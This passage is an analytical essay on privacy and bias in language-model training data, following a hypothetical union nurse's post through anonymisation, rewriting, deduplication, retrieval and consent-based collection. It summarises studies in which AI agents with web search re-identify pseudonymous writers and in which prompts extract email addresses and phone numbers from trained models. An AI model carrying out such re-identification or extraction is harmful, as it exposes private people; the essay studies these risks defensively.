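Pell's colleagues could recognise her without her name, since St Bride's probably has few dialysis nurses with eleven years' service who joined the union in March. Strangers can increasingly identify people from such details too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents internet access and pseudonymous texts. The agents identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interviews about AI with high precision.

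Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared ways of anonymising the same interviews. They kept the 53 of 1,250 transcripts in which an agent had found a specific person or small group, with evidence the researchers could verify. After anonymising these transcripts, they had three AI models with web search try to identify the speakers again.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
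|---|---|---|
| Automatic redaction of names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Targeted masking and rewriting | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

In the targeted method, a web-search model first lists details that could identify the speaker. A language model then rewrites the transcript until it can no longer infer those details. The software compares this rewrite with the original to find the passages that changed, and replaces only those passages in the original, choosing the candidate version that reveals the least identifying information.

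Pell's post might then read: "I've been a hospital nurse for about ten years. I joined the union after managers cut the night shift. Our rep showed us how to log every unsafe shift, and a few months later they reversed the cut." This version keeps the first person and the practical advice.

The last column of the table understates how much of the subject survives, because it measures how many combinations of a fact about the speaker and something the speaker said could still be recovered. The targeted method kept 96 to 98% of what people said about the interview topics, which is more relevant to training a model about unions than the speakers' backgrounds are.

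The test is a limited guide to training data. The attackers were given the anonymised text, whereas someone attacking a trained model would first have to extract it. All 53 speakers were also known to be identifiable, so the rates would be lower for ordinary posts. But Li and colleagues warn that stronger attackers may find clues that these models missed. Rewriting billions of pages several times would also be expensive, so a developer would probably use the method only on pages that a cheaper filter had flagged.

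### The rewriting model's slant

Rewritten text can be good training material. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), models trained on rephrased web text had average benchmark scores 3.4 to 4.4 points above a baseline of 45.5%, whichever family of models did the rephrasing. But a benchmark average doesn't measure whether the rephrasing preserved the opinions in the original text.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models tended to shift opinion in one direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so using several would not necessarily cancel out the slant.

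A model's stated opinions only roughly predict how it will edit other people's posts. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but made other people's posts less favourable to it.

A slanted rewrite could still do much less harm than deletion. In the earlier union example, where members wrote 45% of the texts, deleting all their accounts shifted the balance of the corpus by 18 points. If rewriting instead lowered the favourable share of those accounts by five points, the corpus would shift by 0.45 × 5, or 2.25 points. Rewriting would have to lower that share from 80% to 40% to match deletion.

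Rewriting can also strip a text of tone and detail without changing the position it takes. In *CLEAR* (2025), a model that rewrote arguments tended to make the tone more neutral and dropped many of the premises. The short rewrite of Pell's post similarly omits who taught the nurses to keep the log. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) warns that training on generated text can eliminate rare expressions, which often make a dialect distinctive.

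These losses could build up if each generation of models rewrites the training text for the next. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on human-written biographies, then repeatedly on biographies it had generated. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised a person's occupation. After one round of generated text, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while the model's general knowledge hardly changed. After five rounds, the score was 19.4 and general knowledge had also declined.

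The trend was not uniform. With a different way of generating the biographies, the gap score rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. The initial training on human-written biographies had also raised it, from 10.3 to 13.2.

### Repetition and corpus size

A developer could instead leave the post unedited and try to keep the model from memorising it. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues are well suited to testing this because they were trained on randomly repeated biographies. Many of these biographies were artificial, with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address.

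When 16 copies of a biography were included in 100 billion tokens of training data, the eight-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained most of the others. It did much worse when given only the name. Memorisation was weaker when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens, an effect the researchers call dilution. The one-billion-parameter model needed more copies to memorise a text.

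The finished model did not remember the biographies if they appeared only in the first quarter of training. It remembered more if they appeared only in the last quarter than if they were spread throughout. These results come only from one-billion-parameter models.

Removing duplicates should therefore help. Earlier research cited in *Merlin* (2026) found that removing exact copies cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, though near-copies contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact ones. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. Extraction increased with repetition in the training data and with model size, and they recommend minimising repeated personal information.

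*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) reports less reassuring results. For each of 500 training documents containing an email address or phone number, Maricato gave models the text just before it and sampled 32 continuations. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced the exact address or number for 16.6% of the documents, but did not do so when given unrelated text. The rate was 5.6% for a model with 410 million parameters. Training on a deduplicated corpus did not measurably lower the rate, perhaps partly because those models went through the corpus about one and a half times.

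Differences between the attacks may explain some of the gap between these results. Maricato assumed the attacker already had the preceding text, and some of the identifiers may have appeared in several documents. Someone who knows only Pell's name would have a harder task.

Deduplication and dilution could therefore replace some removal where a private person's trait appears once or twice in a very large corpus. They would work less well for a strike leader named in dozens of differently worded articles. Hubble models trained on paraphrased biographies still revealed personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger of these models did better than the model trained on exact copies at answering questions that gave only a person's name. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that memorisation increased with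 a person's presence on the web and with model size.

Dilution also makes it harder to keep the subject, because adding a lot of unrelated text reduces every other nurse's account as a share of the corpus along with Pell's post. Neither measure alone would satisfy Article 9, which covers collecting and storing the data as well as disclosing them.

### Repeating accounts or collecting new ones

If some members' accounts survive a filter, a developer can give them more weight by repeating them in the training data, but repetition also makes the model more likely to memorise them. One test on the largest Hubble model measured how well an attacker could tell whether a biography had been in the training data, with 0.5 meaning guesswork and 1.0 perfect detection. The score was 0.54 for biographies that appeared once, 0.65 for those that appeared four times and 0.90 for those that appeared sixteen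 times. Developers should therefore anonymise accounts before repeating them.

Repetition can also make a model worse overall. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that repeating even a small part of the corpus can impair predictions of new text. Hubble's inserted passages made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens and did not measurably harm the model, so developers can probably repeat some text about a small subject safely.

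Another option is to ask people for new accounts. A union, unlike a web scraper, is already in contact with the writers, so it could explain to its members how a developer would use their writing and collect it only from those who agree. This could restore the kind of first-person writing that filters are most likely to remove.

A collection of consented accounts needn't be huge to have an effect. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, artificial documents that made up about 1% of the training text changed the model's behaviour more than filtering did. But researchers do not appear to have tested whether such accounts can repair the damage from a privacy filter.

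A union that recruits the writers could also easily end up with its happiest members, which would create a new selection bias. Writers may mention colleagues who never agreed to take part, and a writer who withdraws consent after training faces the same problem as anyone else whose data is already in the model. Volunteers can still be identified, since the 53 identifiable speakers were about 4% of the people who had agreed to Anthropic's interviews.

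### Looking facts up when a user asks

With retrieval, an assistant can search for documents when a user asks a question and put relevant passages into the model's prompt. The model can then use a union's guide to unsafe staffing without having memorised Pell's post, and the operator can remove a page from the index without retraining the model.

Cohen and colleagues tested retrieval with their models trained on anonymised text. On questions from real web searches, the anonymised model answered 44.9% correctly with retrieved Wikipedia passages, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model. It also abstained more often (19% against 11%). But both models depended heavily on the search. The anonymised model scored 89.4 and the ordinary one 86.1 when the search found the right passage, but only 62.7 and 54.3 when it did not.

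Retrieval therefore can't help if no suitable page exists or if the search misses it. It also doesn't solve the privacy problem, because a search may find Pell's original post and show it to the user. An operator could anonymise passages before the model reads them, but this makes ordinary models less accurate. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing names and similar details lowered the average score of a model with 72 billion parameters by 6.9 points, with the largest drop on a test of using retrieved documents.

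### Who bears the cost

Data protection authorities have a strong reply to complaints that filters damage the corpus, which is that nobody can easily make a trained model forget one person. A search engine can delete an index entry, and according to Staufer, Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links. A language model has no such entry, and the only exact way to remove a text is to retrain the model without it. When Wei and colleagues tried three faster methods on a Hubble model, all three also damaged its memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

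The authorities can also argue that weak protection harms public discussion. The EDPB warns that people who feel watched may censor themselves, especially if a model with web search could identify those who meant to write anonymously. The results of Lermen and colleagues make that fear reasonable. If nurses stop writing about disputes, future corpora will lack their accounts, including the parts that no filter would have removed. But the EDPB cites no measurement of how often people censor themselves for this reason.

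A skewed corpus is also easier to fix than a disclosure, because a developer can add better text about unions before training the next model but can't make Pell's employer forget that she is a member.

One objection to filtering is that it can also harm the people whose writing it removes. If filters remove most accounts written by patients or union members, those groups are the most likely to get poorer answers about their own lives, including members who never posted anything and so had no disclosure to protect. Repairing the model later won't help someone who has already acted on a bad answer about an illness.

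Repairing a gap left by filtering also depends on someone noticing it. A person whose data leaks can complain to a regulator, but a nurse who gets a vague answer about unsafe staffing can't tell that a filter caused it.

Disclosure can't be undone, which is a good reason to remove Pell's identity but not her advice about logging unsafe shifts. Where targeted rewriting works, a developer can protect her and keep most of what she wrote. It is much harder to do both in a community so small that almost any honest account identifies its writer. In that case, collecting accounts only with consent at least lets the people who would bear the risk decide whether better answers are worth it.
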